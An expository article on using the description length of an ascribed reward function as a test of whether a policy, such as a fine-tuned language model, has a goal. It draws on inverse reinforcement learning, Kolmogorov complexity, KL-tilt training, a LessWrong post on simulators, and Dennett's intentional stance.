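# Simplicity of the ascribed reward as a test of whether a policy has a goal

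## Policies, rewards and description length

Simplicity of the ascribed reward is a proposed test of whether a system has a goal. People often explain behavior by goals, as when they say that a chess program moves a rook in order to win. In machine learning, a standard way to make such an explanation exact is to write down a reward function, a rule that assigns scores, and claim that the system behaves so as to score as highly as possible. But every behavior maximizes some reward function, so this claim alone carries no information. Under the proposed test, an ascribed goal counts only if its description is shorter than a direct description of the behavior.

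The test uses policies and rewards from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which systems learn from numerical scores, and a measure of description length from algorithmic information theory, which studies how far programs can compress data. Language models are an obvious place to apply the test, since developers often train them with a reward and users often attribute goals to them.

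### Policies and the rewards that fit them

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A thermostat follows a very small policy. The situations are temperatures, the actions are "heat on" and "heat off", and the policy is deterministic because every probability is 0 or 1. A language model is also a policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, treat the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or a fragment of one) as the action, which adds that token to the text. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole completion, so we can equally regard the model as a rule that picks completions for prompts.

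A reward function scores states, actions or whole completions. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. When behavior continues indefinitely, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step so that the total stays finite.

Suppose a robot in a corridor of four cells moves left in cell 1, where it bumps into the wall, right in cells 2 and 3, and left in cell 4. If it starts in cell 2, it ends up moving back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever. Suppose also that the reward is 1 whenever the robot's action matches this list and 0 otherwise. The robot receives 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so its policy is optimal. A policy that does anything else in a cell it visits receives less.

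The argument also applies outside the corridor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write down the same reward for an arbitrary deterministic policy, whether it is a grandmaster's or a broken robot's. This is a trivial ascription because the reward only restates what the policy does.

The reward that is zero everywhere is even simpler, and all policies are optimal for it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses *trivial* in this narrower sense, for a reward that ranks all the policies under comparison equally. The zero reward is easy to rule out because it fails to distinguish the robot from anything else. A reward given for whatever the robot does is harder to rule out on those grounds, since it separates policies sharply and ranks the robot's policy highest. This leaves open which ascriptions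 are more than trivial.

Before that question can apply to language models, the notion of optimality needs loosening. An optimal policy has no reason to randomize except between equally good options, whereas a language model spreads its probability over a great many completions. The usual remedy is to reward spread as well. A *soft-optimal* policy maximizes expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy distributes its probability. For a reward $r$ on whole completions, the soft-optimal policy gives completion $y$ of prompt $x$ the probability

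$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(r(x,y'))}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all completions $y'$ and makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a prompt has only two completions, with rewards 1 and 0, the soft-optimal policy picks the better one about 73% of the time. Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change this probability, but multiplying both by 10 raises it to over 99.99%. The scale of the reward therefore affects a soft-optimal policy, although it doesn't affect an ordinary optimal one.

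Each reward has exactly one soft-optimal policy, so the zero reward now fits only the policy that chooses uniformly at random. But a reward can still be trivially ascribed to any language model that gives every completion nonzero probability. If the reward for each completion is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, the exponential in the soft-optimal policy undoes the logarithm, and the policy is exactly the model. This log-probability reward is about as complex as the model itself.

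### The premise of inverse reinforcement learning

The idea that a real goal should be shorter to describe than the behavior it produces comes from inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of finding the reward from observed, optimal behavior. They noted that a large set of reward functions, including the zero reward, makes the observed policy optimal, and called this degeneracy. They proposed heuristics for choosing among these rewards. One prefers rewards under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by a wide margin. Another, described in The Gradient's introduction to the field, *Learning from humans*, is a crude preference for simplicity. It penalizes the size of the rewards, which drives most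 of them to zero, so that only a few states carry any reward.

The reason to recover the reward instead of copying the behavior directly is that the reward function is, in Ng and Russell's words as quoted by The Gradient, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a policy for a maze with a thousand junctions, written as a table, needs a direction for every junction, while the reward can be written in one line as 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere. If the walls move, much of the table changes but the reward stays the same.

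Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the premise more practical by modeling the expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, these might be speed, distance to the next car and position in the lane, so a few weights would summarize the driver's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to this paper the claim that the reward usually represents a task much more succinctly than the policy does, especially when the task involves planning.

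The premise has been productive, but it is a motivating assumption that nobody has proved in general. A short reward that fits the behavior also need not be the right one. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states and two actions, in which the true reward is 1 for being in one of the states. Two experts have this reward but act under different transition laws (the rules by which actions lead to new states). The exact negative of the true reward, which is just as short apart from a minus sign, fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly, because their actions have little or no influence on where they end up. Under a third law, where actions do matter, a policy trained on the negated reward performs very badly when measured by the true one.

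Developers of language models commonly build the reward model, the network that scores completions, from the same architecture as the policy, so it is at least as large. Swamy and colleagues point out that the classical argument, which relies on rewards being simpler than policies, does not carry over easily to this case, but they defend a version of it. For many problems, checking an answer is widely thought to be simpler than producing one. They find most support for the hypothesis that two-stage training works well because it first learns a relatively simple checker and then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple checkers. On this account, the relevant simplicity is that of the learned scoring rule, and the network's size is a poor guide to it.

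If genuine goals have shorter descriptions than the behavior they produce, then comparing the length of the reward ascribed to a policy with the length of the policy's behavior is a test of whether the policy has a goal. A reward that is as long as the behavior provides no evidence of a goal. Applying the test requires a way to measure description length.

### Description length

The description length of an object $x$ is the number of bits in its shortest description in some fixed language. If any computer program counts as a description, this is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, which is called the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$ and usually written $K(x)$.

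A program of a few dozen characters can print a string of a million binary digits that repeats "01" half a million times. If the digits instead record a million tosses of a fair coin, there is almost certainly no better program than one that contains the whole string and prints it. Most strings have no pattern that a program could use. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$ but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

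The conditional description length $K(x \mid y)$ is the number of bits needed to describe $x$ when $y$ is already known. For example, flipping every digit of the coin-toss string produces a string that is just as patternless and takes about a million bits to describe on its own. Given the original, the description is only the instruction "flip every digit". An object can therefore be extremely complex and still differ from another object in a very simple way, and the same may be true of a language model before and after further training.

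Under these definitions, description length depends on the language used. Switching languages changes every description length by at most a constant, because a program that translates one language into another has a fixed length. But Armstrong and Mindermann stress that this constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, anyone can invent a language that describes one chosen object with the single character "0" and everything else with very long strings. Which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem. In practice, a difference of millions of bits between two descriptions is meaningful unless someone designed the language to produce it, while a difference of a few bits is not.

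Another difficulty is that no program can compute $K(x)$ for every string $x$. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that program would itself be a description of the string, much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. We can find upper bounds, because any program that prints a string shows that the string's complexity is at most the program's length. But failing to find a short program proves little. Ordinary compression software finds no pattern in the digits of pi, for example, though a short program generates them. So we can show that a reward is simple by giving a short description of it, but the claim that a policy is complex will usually rest on failed attempts to compress it.

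The maze looks different in this light. Since any program counts as a description, one description of the policy consists of the map, the reward and a routine that searches for the shortest way out. Up to a small overhead,

$$K(\text{policy}) \le K(\text{map}) + K(\text{reward}) + K(\text{search routine})$$

The reward is shorter than the policy because the policy has the details of the map built into it and the reward does not. If the map is given, the policy can be described almost as briefly as the reward and the search routine together. Description length also depends on how much computation is allowed. The rules of chess plus an exhaustive search make a short program for perfect play, but it would take too much computation ever to run, and any description of strong play that a real machine can use is much longer. A claim that a goal is shorter than the behavior is therefore incomplete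 without a statement of what information is given and how much computation a description may use.

### Tilting a reference model

For a fine-tuned language model, a natural candidate for the policy that adds nothing to the description length is the model that training started from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chat models, developers fit a reward model to people's preferences between answers, then train the language model to score well on it while penalizing departure from a *reference model*. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes that the reference model is often, though not necessarily, the base model, which is trained only to predict text. In the classical procedure for chat models, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it is usually a model that has already had some supervised training.

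The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$: the average, over completions drawn from the new policy $q$, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability under $q$ and the probability under the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. For each prompt, training aims to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

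where the first term is the expected reward of a completion drawn from $q$. The policy that maximizes this expression is the *KL tilt* of the reference model:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities of completion $y$ given prompt $x$ under the tuned model and the reference model. The reward is $r(x,y)$, and $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all completions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The positive number $\beta$ sets "how much reward is needed to justify departing" from the reference by a given distance (*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, 2022).

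The proof is short. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives it by rewriting the objective as $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $q$. The first is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $q$ is the tilt. The formula itself is much older than language models: *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces it to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. (That work multiplies the reward by $\beta$ where the formula above divides by it, so a large $\beta$ there corresponds to a small one here.)

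Suppose the reference model gives a curt answer 90% of the time and a polite one 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the polite answer and 0 for the curt one. The tuned model gives the polite answer about 23% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 45% with $\beta = 0.5$, and 86% with $\beta = 0.25$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-reward completions among those the reference model could produce, since a completion with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. As $\beta$ grows, the tuned model approaches the reference. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference that gives every completion the same probability, the tilt reduces to the soft-optimal policy.

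One can also read the formula backwards. Given a reference model and a tuned model, solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This is the *implicit reward*, the reward for which the tuned model would be the exact KL tilt of its reference. The last term is the same for every completion of a given prompt, so the two models determine the reward only up to a constant per prompt, and up to the scale $\beta$. Training reaches the tilt only approximately. Swamy and colleagues show that even perfect optimization finds only the policy closest to the tilt, in KL divergence, among those the network can represent.

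If a tuned model is an exact tilt of its reference model, anyone with the reference model can rebuild the tuned one from the reward and $\beta$. So $K(\pi \mid \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is at most the description length of the reward and $\beta$ together, plus a small overhead. If the reward were a rule as short as "be polite", a tuned model with billions of parameters could in principle take only a few hundred bits to describe given its reference.

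## Why the log-probability reward is as complex as the policy

Every language model is soft-optimal for its own log-probability reward, because the exponential undoes the logarithm and the model's probabilities already add up to 1. This is true of a base model and of a network with random parameters that writes gibberish. The simplicity test can reject this reward only because of its length, which requires showing that no encoding makes the reward much shorter than the model.

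### Two short programs

A policy and a reward are both functions, so the description length of either is the length of the shortest program that computes it, to as many digits as anyone requests. (The digits matter because a reward rounded to two decimals would only determine an approximate policy.)

Suppose we have a program for the policy. We get a program for the reward by adding a few instructions: run the policy on the prompt and on each successive stretch of the completion, take the logarithm of the probability of the token that comes next, and add up the logarithms. Now suppose we have a program for the reward instead. Exponentiating the score gives the probability of the whole completion. To get the probability of a single next token, add up the probabilities of all completions that begin with the text so far followed by that token, and divide by the total for all completions that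 begin with the text so far. Developers cap the length of completions, so both sums are finite and the program will finish them eventually. Writing $r_\pi$ for the log-probability reward,

$$K(r_\pi) \le K(\pi) + c_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad K(\pi) \le K(r_\pi) + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the added instructions. The same few lines of code serve a toy model with ten parameters and a model with a trillion. A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up to 16 billion bits to write down, and a few thousand bits of extra instructions are negligible next to that. If the model turns out to compress well, the reward compresses equally well.

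The cap on length is a real assumption. According to the course notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), no general-purpose algorithm can sum scores over infinitely many strings, and under certain assumptions no program can decide whether such a sum is finite. This matters less for log-probabilities than for an arbitrary reward, because the probabilities already sum to 1.

Other rewards fit the model too, because adding a constant to the scores of all completions of a prompt leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. The constant can differ between prompts, so adding a random one for each of a million prompts lengthens the reward's description by as many bits as the constants take. But no reward that fits can have a much shorter description than the policy, because the soft-optimal formula converts any such reward back into the policy. So $K(\pi) \le K(r) + c$ for every such reward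 $r$, and the log-probability reward has the shortest description, up to a constant.

Swamy and colleagues state the correspondence for whole classes of models. They define a *local* reward model as the sum of a policy's log-probabilities over the tokens of a completion,

$$r_\pi(\xi) = \sum_{h} \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h)$$

where $\xi$ is a prompt with its completion, $a_h$ is the token at position $h$ and $s_h$ is the text before it. The set of these rewards is isomorphic to the set of policies, which means that each policy has one such reward and each such reward belongs to one policy. A one-to-one matching wouldn't settle the question of length by itself, since an arbitrary matching could need a list as long as the objects it matches. The lengths agree because a short program carries out the matching in each direction.

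They also prove what the matching implies for training on preference data, which consists of pairs of completions with a record of the one that people preferred. One route is to fit a reward model that makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible and then compute its soft-optimal policy. The other is to fit the policy to the pairs directly, with its summed log-probabilities as the scores. If the reward class is exactly the class of summed log-probabilities and optimization is perfect, both routes end at the same policy. A second theorem brings in a reference model and an assumption about what the network can represent. It equates the two-stage route with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the log-ratios between the tuned model and the reference. Passing through a reward that merely re-encodes a policy changes nothing. (Real training violates the assumptions, and in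 their experiments the two routes give different results.)

### The same argument relative to a reference model

A tuned model inherits most of its complexity from its reference model, so it makes sense to count only what tuning adds. The tuned model's implicit reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt. If a base model is used as its own reference, its implicit reward is zero everywhere. That reward takes a few bits to describe, and there is no departure from the reference for a goal to explain. If the reference instead gives all completions the same probability, the same base model's reward takes as many bits to describe as the model itself.

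For a tuned model, the length of the implicit reward follows from the definitions alone, with no need for a published theorem. Treat $\beta$ and the reference model as known, and let $r$ be any reward for which $\pi$ is the exact KL tilt of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Anyone with $r$ and the reference model can compute the tilt, so

$$K(\pi \mid \pi_{\text{ref}}, \beta) \le K(r \mid \pi_{\text{ref}}, \beta) + c_3$$

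One reward in this class is the log-ratio reward $r_0 = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Anyone with both models can compute it by running them, dividing and taking a logarithm, so

$$K(r_0 \mid \pi_{\text{ref}}, \beta) \le K(\pi \mid \pi_{\text{ref}}, \beta) + c_4$$

By the first inequality, no reward in the class can be much shorter than the tuned policy given the reference. By the second, at least one is hardly longer. Therefore

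$$\min_r K(r \mid \pi_{\text{ref}}, \beta) = K(\pi \mid \pi_{\text{ref}}, \beta) \quad \text{up to a constant}$$

In other words, the shortest implicit reward of a tuned model is as long as the description of the difference between the two models.

We measure the complexity of both the reward and the policy given the reference model, so a complex reward can look simple. Suppose tuning only sharpens the reference model, so that each completion's new probability is proportional to the square of its old one. The tilt formula produces exactly this for the reward $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. That reward takes one line to write if the reference model is given, but otherwise it is as long as the reference model, and nobody could state the supposed goal without pointing to the model. A rule like "prefer shorter answers" is brief with or without the reference model.

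As an example of how a short reward changes a model's probabilities, suppose a prompt has three completions, to which the reference model gives probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The reward is 1 for the second completion and 0 for the others, and $\beta = 1$. Multiplying the second probability by $e \approx 2.718$ gives 0.815. The three numbers now sum to $Z \approx 1.515$, and dividing each by $Z$ gives the tuned model's probabilities.

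| | First completion | Second completion | Third completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuned probability | 0.330 | 0.538 | 0.132 |
| Log-ratio | −0.416 | 0.584 | −0.416 |
| Log-ratio plus $\log Z$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Someone with only the two models could compute the log-ratios and recover the reward by adding $\log Z \approx 0.416$ to each. Even without $Z$, they could subtract one log-ratio from another and find a gap of exactly 1. One rule and a constant describe the changes in all three probabilities.

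With three completions, a table is about as short as a rule, so a model that follows a rule differs clearly from one that doesn't only when there are many prompts. Suppose there are a million prompts like this one. In one tuned model, the reward always goes to the second completion, and the rule still takes one line. In another, the rewarded completion was drawn at random for each prompt. Where the first was drawn, the log-ratios are 0.380, −0.620 and −0.620. Where the third was drawn, they are −0.295, −0.295 and 0.705. An implicit reward of zeros and ones fits this model exactly too, but it is a lookup table of random draws, so describing it takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits per prompt, or almost 1.6 million bits in all. The KL divergence from the reference model doesn't reflect this difference in complexity. It is about 0.12 for a prompt where the second completion gets the reward and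 about 0.11 for the others, so the model with the simple rule has moved slightly further from the reference.

### When computation is free

The inequality $K(\pi) \le K(r) + c$ is a problem for the simplicity test because it holds for every reward that makes a policy soft-optimal, including a short and sensible one. For example, a model tuned by the rule "prefer shorter answers" has a short description given its reference. One more instruction computes the log-ratio reward from the model, so this trivial reward is also short, and nearly the same length as the sensible one. No reward that makes a policy soft-optimal is shorter than the policy by more than a constant, so every system, whatever its goals, would fail a test that requires a large gap.

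Language models are an especially clean case because their environment only appends each token to the text. Other environments contribute bits of their own, as the map did in the maze. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proves a general bound for deterministic environments that an agent acts in for $t$ steps. Up to a constant, the simplest policy with the highest possible reward has a description no longer than that of the environment plus $K(t)$, where the environment includes its rules, its reward function and any other agents. The proof uses a brute-force search program that simulates the environment, tries every sequence of $t$ actions, and keeps the one with the highest reward. The search code adds only a fixed number of bits, however long it runs.

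The reverse bound fails because, as Hernández-Orallo points out, a complicated environment can have a very simple best policy. In his example, the environment outputs a sequence that no program can compress, and the best action is a simple function of the latest observation, such as copying it. A policy that copies each observation is simple, even though the list of its actions is as patternless as the observations. To measure how complex the behavior is, we should therefore compress the rule that maps situations to actions, because a log of what the system did in one environment can be far longer than that rule.

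We can infer little from these bounds about what a real machine can do. Hernández-Orallo notes that the upper bound would fail for complexity measures that take time into account, such as Leonid Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. His example is chess, where knowing the rules does not make the best move easy to compute.

The common intuition that goals are simpler than the means to them relies on such limits. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives the example of "get to the airport", which is simpler to describe than how to get there, and predicts that the gap will widen as agents become more capable while human objectives stay about as complex as they are now. As with the maze, though, given a map and unlimited computation, a description of the route would be hardly longer than a description of the goal. More capable agents do have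 longer policies, but much of the added length may be knowledge of the world and computational shortcuts.

Comparing the lengths of the reward and the policy becomes informative again if we count only programs that answer within a set number of steps, with a little room to spare. Turning a policy into its log-probability reward still takes only one run of the policy per token, so that reward stays about as long as the policy. Turning an arbitrary reward into a policy may take far more steps than the limit allows. A program for the reward "win the game" can therefore be much shorter than any fast program that plays well, but a program for the player's log-probabilities cannot. Limiting the size of the circuit that computes the policy can have a similar effect. Swamy and colleagues also have computation in mind when they suggest that rewards are often simpler than policies, and they give circuit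 depth (the longest chain of elementary operations from input to output) as an example of a measure.

Swamy and colleagues describe the asymmetry by saying that isomorphisms "aren't necessarily a two-way street". The numbers a language model computes for each possible next token, just before converting them to probabilities, are the values of a *soft Q-function*. For each token, this is the logarithm of the sum of $\exp(r)$ over all completions that continue from that token, so it already includes the consequences of choosing it. Converting between the Q-function and the policy takes only a logarithm or an exponential, but getting from the reward to either of them requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. The log-probability reward is like the Q-function because it already includes the results of that planning. If a completion is only one token long, the reward and the Q-function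 are the same, and they expect no difference in complexity between learning the reward and learning the policy. This applies to the table with three completions if each completion is a single token.

Another option is to treat the reference model and the planner, the function that turns a reward into a policy, as given. The goal-based description then consists of the reward alone, and we can compare it with a direct description that gets neither, such as a complete list of the tuned model's parameters. This comparison is nontrivial, but most of the savings may come from the reference model. If the direct description gets the reference too, the reward's advantage is at most about the length of the planner, because a direct description can always include a copy of it. The planner is a few lines of code for soft optimality, but it could be very long if it models all of a person's biases and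 mistakes. Limiting running time doesn't remove every difficulty with planners either, and Armstrong and Mindermann explore how their negative results about inferring preferences extend to complexity measures that include computation time.

### Why normalizing is expensive

The slow step in computing a policy from a reward is the sum $Z(x)$ over all completions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ completions of 100 tokens. A language model avoids this sum by normalizing one token at a time, which here takes 100 sums over 50,000 terms, or five million terms in all. This works only because the model supplies normalized probabilities at every step, which a reward on whole completions does not. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example, the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love". Checking the last word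 is easy, but computing the probability exactly means adding up the probabilities of all the texts that end that way, and the number of such texts grows exponentially with the length.

Skipping the sum gives a different distribution. Suppose a model starts a two-word answer with "very" or "not", each half the time. After "very", the next word is "bad" 90% of the time and "good" otherwise. After "not", it is "bad" 10% of the time and "good" otherwise. We want the model's distribution over answers that don't contain "bad". "Very good" had probability 0.05 and "not good" 0.45, so after rescaling they should have 10% and 90%. If we instead block "bad" whenever it comes up and rescale the remaining words, the model still begins with "very" half the time, so each answer comes out at 50%. Giving the first word the right probabilities requires calculating in advance how likely each choice is to lead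 to "bad".

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, study this kind of target, a reference model restricted to the completions that pass a yes-or-no check, with the probabilities scaled up to add to 1. In the terms used here, it is a KL tilt whose reward is 0 for passing and minus infinity for failing, so the reward is as short as the check. Fine-tuning alone can't reach the target because it never brings a token's probability to exactly zero. Blocking tokens distorts the distribution, as in the example above. They also prove that, unless P = NP, for some fast reference model and fast check, no model that writes token by token with a reasonable amount of computation per token has the target distribution.

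The proof uses a reference model that writes a puzzle whose solutions are quick to check but slow to find, then a random attempt at a solution. The check accepts only correct solutions, so the restricted model can write only solvable puzzles, each followed by a correct solution. If the restricted model were a fast token-by-token model, one could quickly tell from its probabilities while writing a puzzle whether the puzzle has a solution. That would give a quick way to solve problems that most computer scientists believe cannot be solved quickly.

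*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021), which inspired this theorem, describes ways of scoring strings that a short, fast program can compute, but for which the probability of the next symbol is extremely hard to compute. Under a common assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, a model that must give these probabilities quickly for all strings up to length $n$ needs a number of parameters that grows faster than any polynomial in $n$, however much training data it has. A fixed program suffices if its running time is unlimited, and a fast model suffices if it may be exponentially large, since it can store the answers in a table. Such a score is a reward that stays short while every fast policy for it becomes enormous, which is the situation the simplicity test needs.

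Short rewards with hard-to-compute policies also turn up outside such constructions. Linguists once described the sound forms of words with long sequences of rules. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) presents Optimality Theory, which spread in the 1990s, as replacing these procedures with simpler, direct descriptions of the rewards they seemed designed to obtain. Lin and colleagues list finding the best form under Optimality Theory among the hard problems to which their limits apply. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that exact normalization is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP) even when the only requirement is an ending at a fixed length. The problem is tractable when each token depends only on the one before it.

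A short program can sample from the exact tilt, but it may take a long time to run. For a yes-or-no check, it draws completions from the reference model until one passes. Kim and colleagues note that this reproduces the target exactly but becomes slow when passing is rare. If one completion in a million passes, it takes a million draws on average. For a reward with a known maximum $r_{\max}$, the program accepts each draw with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$. In the example with three completions, it always accepts the second and accepts the others 37% of the time, so the second makes up 54% of accepted draws, as in the table. The sampler can be as short as the reward because it is allowed to run for a long time, and plain description length does not count running time.

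Every language model in use computes its next-token probabilities quickly, so in the hard cases none can be the exact tilt for its training reward. The implicit reward, which fits the model exactly, must therefore differ from the training reward. Even if the training reward is one line long, the implicit reward must also encode every place where the model falls short of it.

### Dense, shallow and short

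*Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, a post on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, gives a separate argument for treating base models as goalless. A simulator, or predictor, is a model trained to predict, and a utility function scores outcomes, much like a reward. During training, each of a predictor's outputs is immediately scored against the text that really came next. The post treats these scores as a reward function that is broad, since it covers a huge range of situations, and dense, since every output receives an informative score. An agent that learns from one reward at the end of a long game has to discover useful intermediate steps by itself, so its training is compatible with many different goals. A predictor's training is compatible with far fewer goals because it includes trillions of immediate scores.

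If we describe such a model as wanting anything, its values are shallow, in that they concern only producing the right output in the given context and are satisfied as soon as it does. Acting on the outside world wouldn't help, so the model has no reason to do it. The post places systems on a spectrum, from a utility that singles out a tiny target in an enormous space of possibilities to one that directly specifies the output for every input. It also concedes that training constrains behavior much less on unfamiliar inputs, that an inner process with its own goals could in principle survive there, and that a predictor without goals can still simulate an agent that has them.

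Commenters raised three objections. One was that a model that imitates conversations well could simulate a committee of ten smart people talking at a thousand times normal speed, and that with network access the committee could pursue plans in the world. The author agreed, and said that understanding these concepts is necessary but not sufficient for one path to safety.

Another commenter objected that "utility" and "reward" normally apply to states of the world, not to a model's outputs. The author replied that an agent's own behavior is part of the world, and compared the case to reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. For example, a robot that should reach a distant point might be rewarded for forward speed. Designers can make the reward more detailed until it specifies every action, and no step along the way makes it a different kind of thing. The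 reply is sound as far as it goes, but calling something a reward settles little. A reward that specifies every action is a copy of the policy, so the claim that a system maximizes it adds nothing to a description of the policy.

The commenter also called the thesis more or less a tautology, because simulators are by definition the result of training for good predictions. But the post does contain a substantive prediction, that models trained this way will tend not to take steps toward distant goals, and the author said this needed testing. The commenter added that the thesis doesn't depend on token-by-token training, because other predictors learn from scores on whole sequences, and the author agreed.

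The simplicity test needs to distinguish a reward's description length from its density and its lack of intermediate steps, because these properties vary independently. Four rewards illustrate this.

| Reward | Does it score every output informatively? | Does a high score take intermediate steps? | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for each letter "e" in the text | Yes | No | A line |
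| A base model's own log-probabilities | Yes | No | About that of the model |
| One point for winning a game of chess | No | Yes | A line, given the rules |
| One point for arranging a million tiles to match a record of coin tosses | No | Yes | About a million bits |

The letter-counting reward is as dense and shallow as a base model's log-probabilities, yet the reward ascribed to a system that filled every page with the letter "e" would be very short to describe. The tile reward requires long planning, and its description is still mostly a list. Density and shallowness are therefore a reason to expect little planning from base models, but not a reason to call their log-probability reward trivial. The two short programs show why it is trivial without assuming anything about planning.

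The post's dense reward also differs from the log-probability reward. The dense reward is the training signal, which scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the next token in the corpus (the training text). That rule takes one sentence to state to someone who already has the corpus. The log-probability reward refers to no corpus and scores completions by the finished model's own probabilities. But for someone with the corpus, the random seed and unlimited time, even the finished model can be described briefly as the result of running the training code, which may be a few thousand lines long. So "predict this corpus" can be a short or a very long account of a base model, depending on whether the corpus counts toward its length.

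## The intentional stance as a test of useful ascription

In philosophy, the problem of trivial ascription arises as a question about which things have beliefs and desires. Beliefs and desires explain what people do, but with enough ingenuity anyone can invent some that explain the behavior of furniture. Daniel Dennett proposed judging such ascriptions by how well they predict behavior. *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the idea of a system whose behavior we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett added the stricter condition that the ascriptions predict the behavior "reliably and voluminously", and argued that meeting this condition is all it takes to really be a believer.

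The proposal rests on a comparison of three strategies for prediction, which Dennett calls stances and sets out again in *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007). From the *physical stance*, we predict what a system will do from its material makeup and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we ignore the makeup and assume that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium requires the physical stance. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

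In reinforcement learning, the desires correspond roughly to a reward, the beliefs to a model of the environment, and the assumption of rationality to a planner. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and weakens that assumption where the facts require it, much as a planner can include mistakes.

Predictions from the intentional stance are usually coarse. A typical chess position has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, and the stance often narrows the choice only to those. Someone using it can't predict a politician's exact words but may be able to predict with high confidence that the politician will side with the unions.

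### The lectern and the thermostat

Dennett considers the objection that if anything whose behavior can be predicted from ascribed beliefs and desires is a believer, then everything is. His example is the lectern in the room where he is speaking. Suppose the lectern is fully rational, believes that it stands at the center of the civilized world, and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does.

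His answer is that ascribing beliefs and desires to the lectern gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. We knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

A lectern would pass the simplicity test if a short reward were enough, since we can ascribe to it a reward of 1 for staying put and 0 for moving. It fails because "does nothing" describes its behavior at least as briefly and needs no planner. The log-probability reward of a language model fails for the same reason, although there the reward and the description of the behavior are both very long.

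The thermostat is harder to classify. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, wanted criteria for deciding which mental qualities a given machine has, and defended ascribing beliefs to a thermostat, partly as a deliberate provocation. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off at a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo.

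McCarthy judges a whole set of ascribed beliefs and goals at once. The beliefs should be fairly consistent and change sensibly with new information, and the more of the machine's behavior we can explain as pursuit of its goals, the better. If a smaller set of beliefs accounts for everything that a larger set does, he prefers the smaller one, so he ascribes no beliefs to a stone that never changes or acts.

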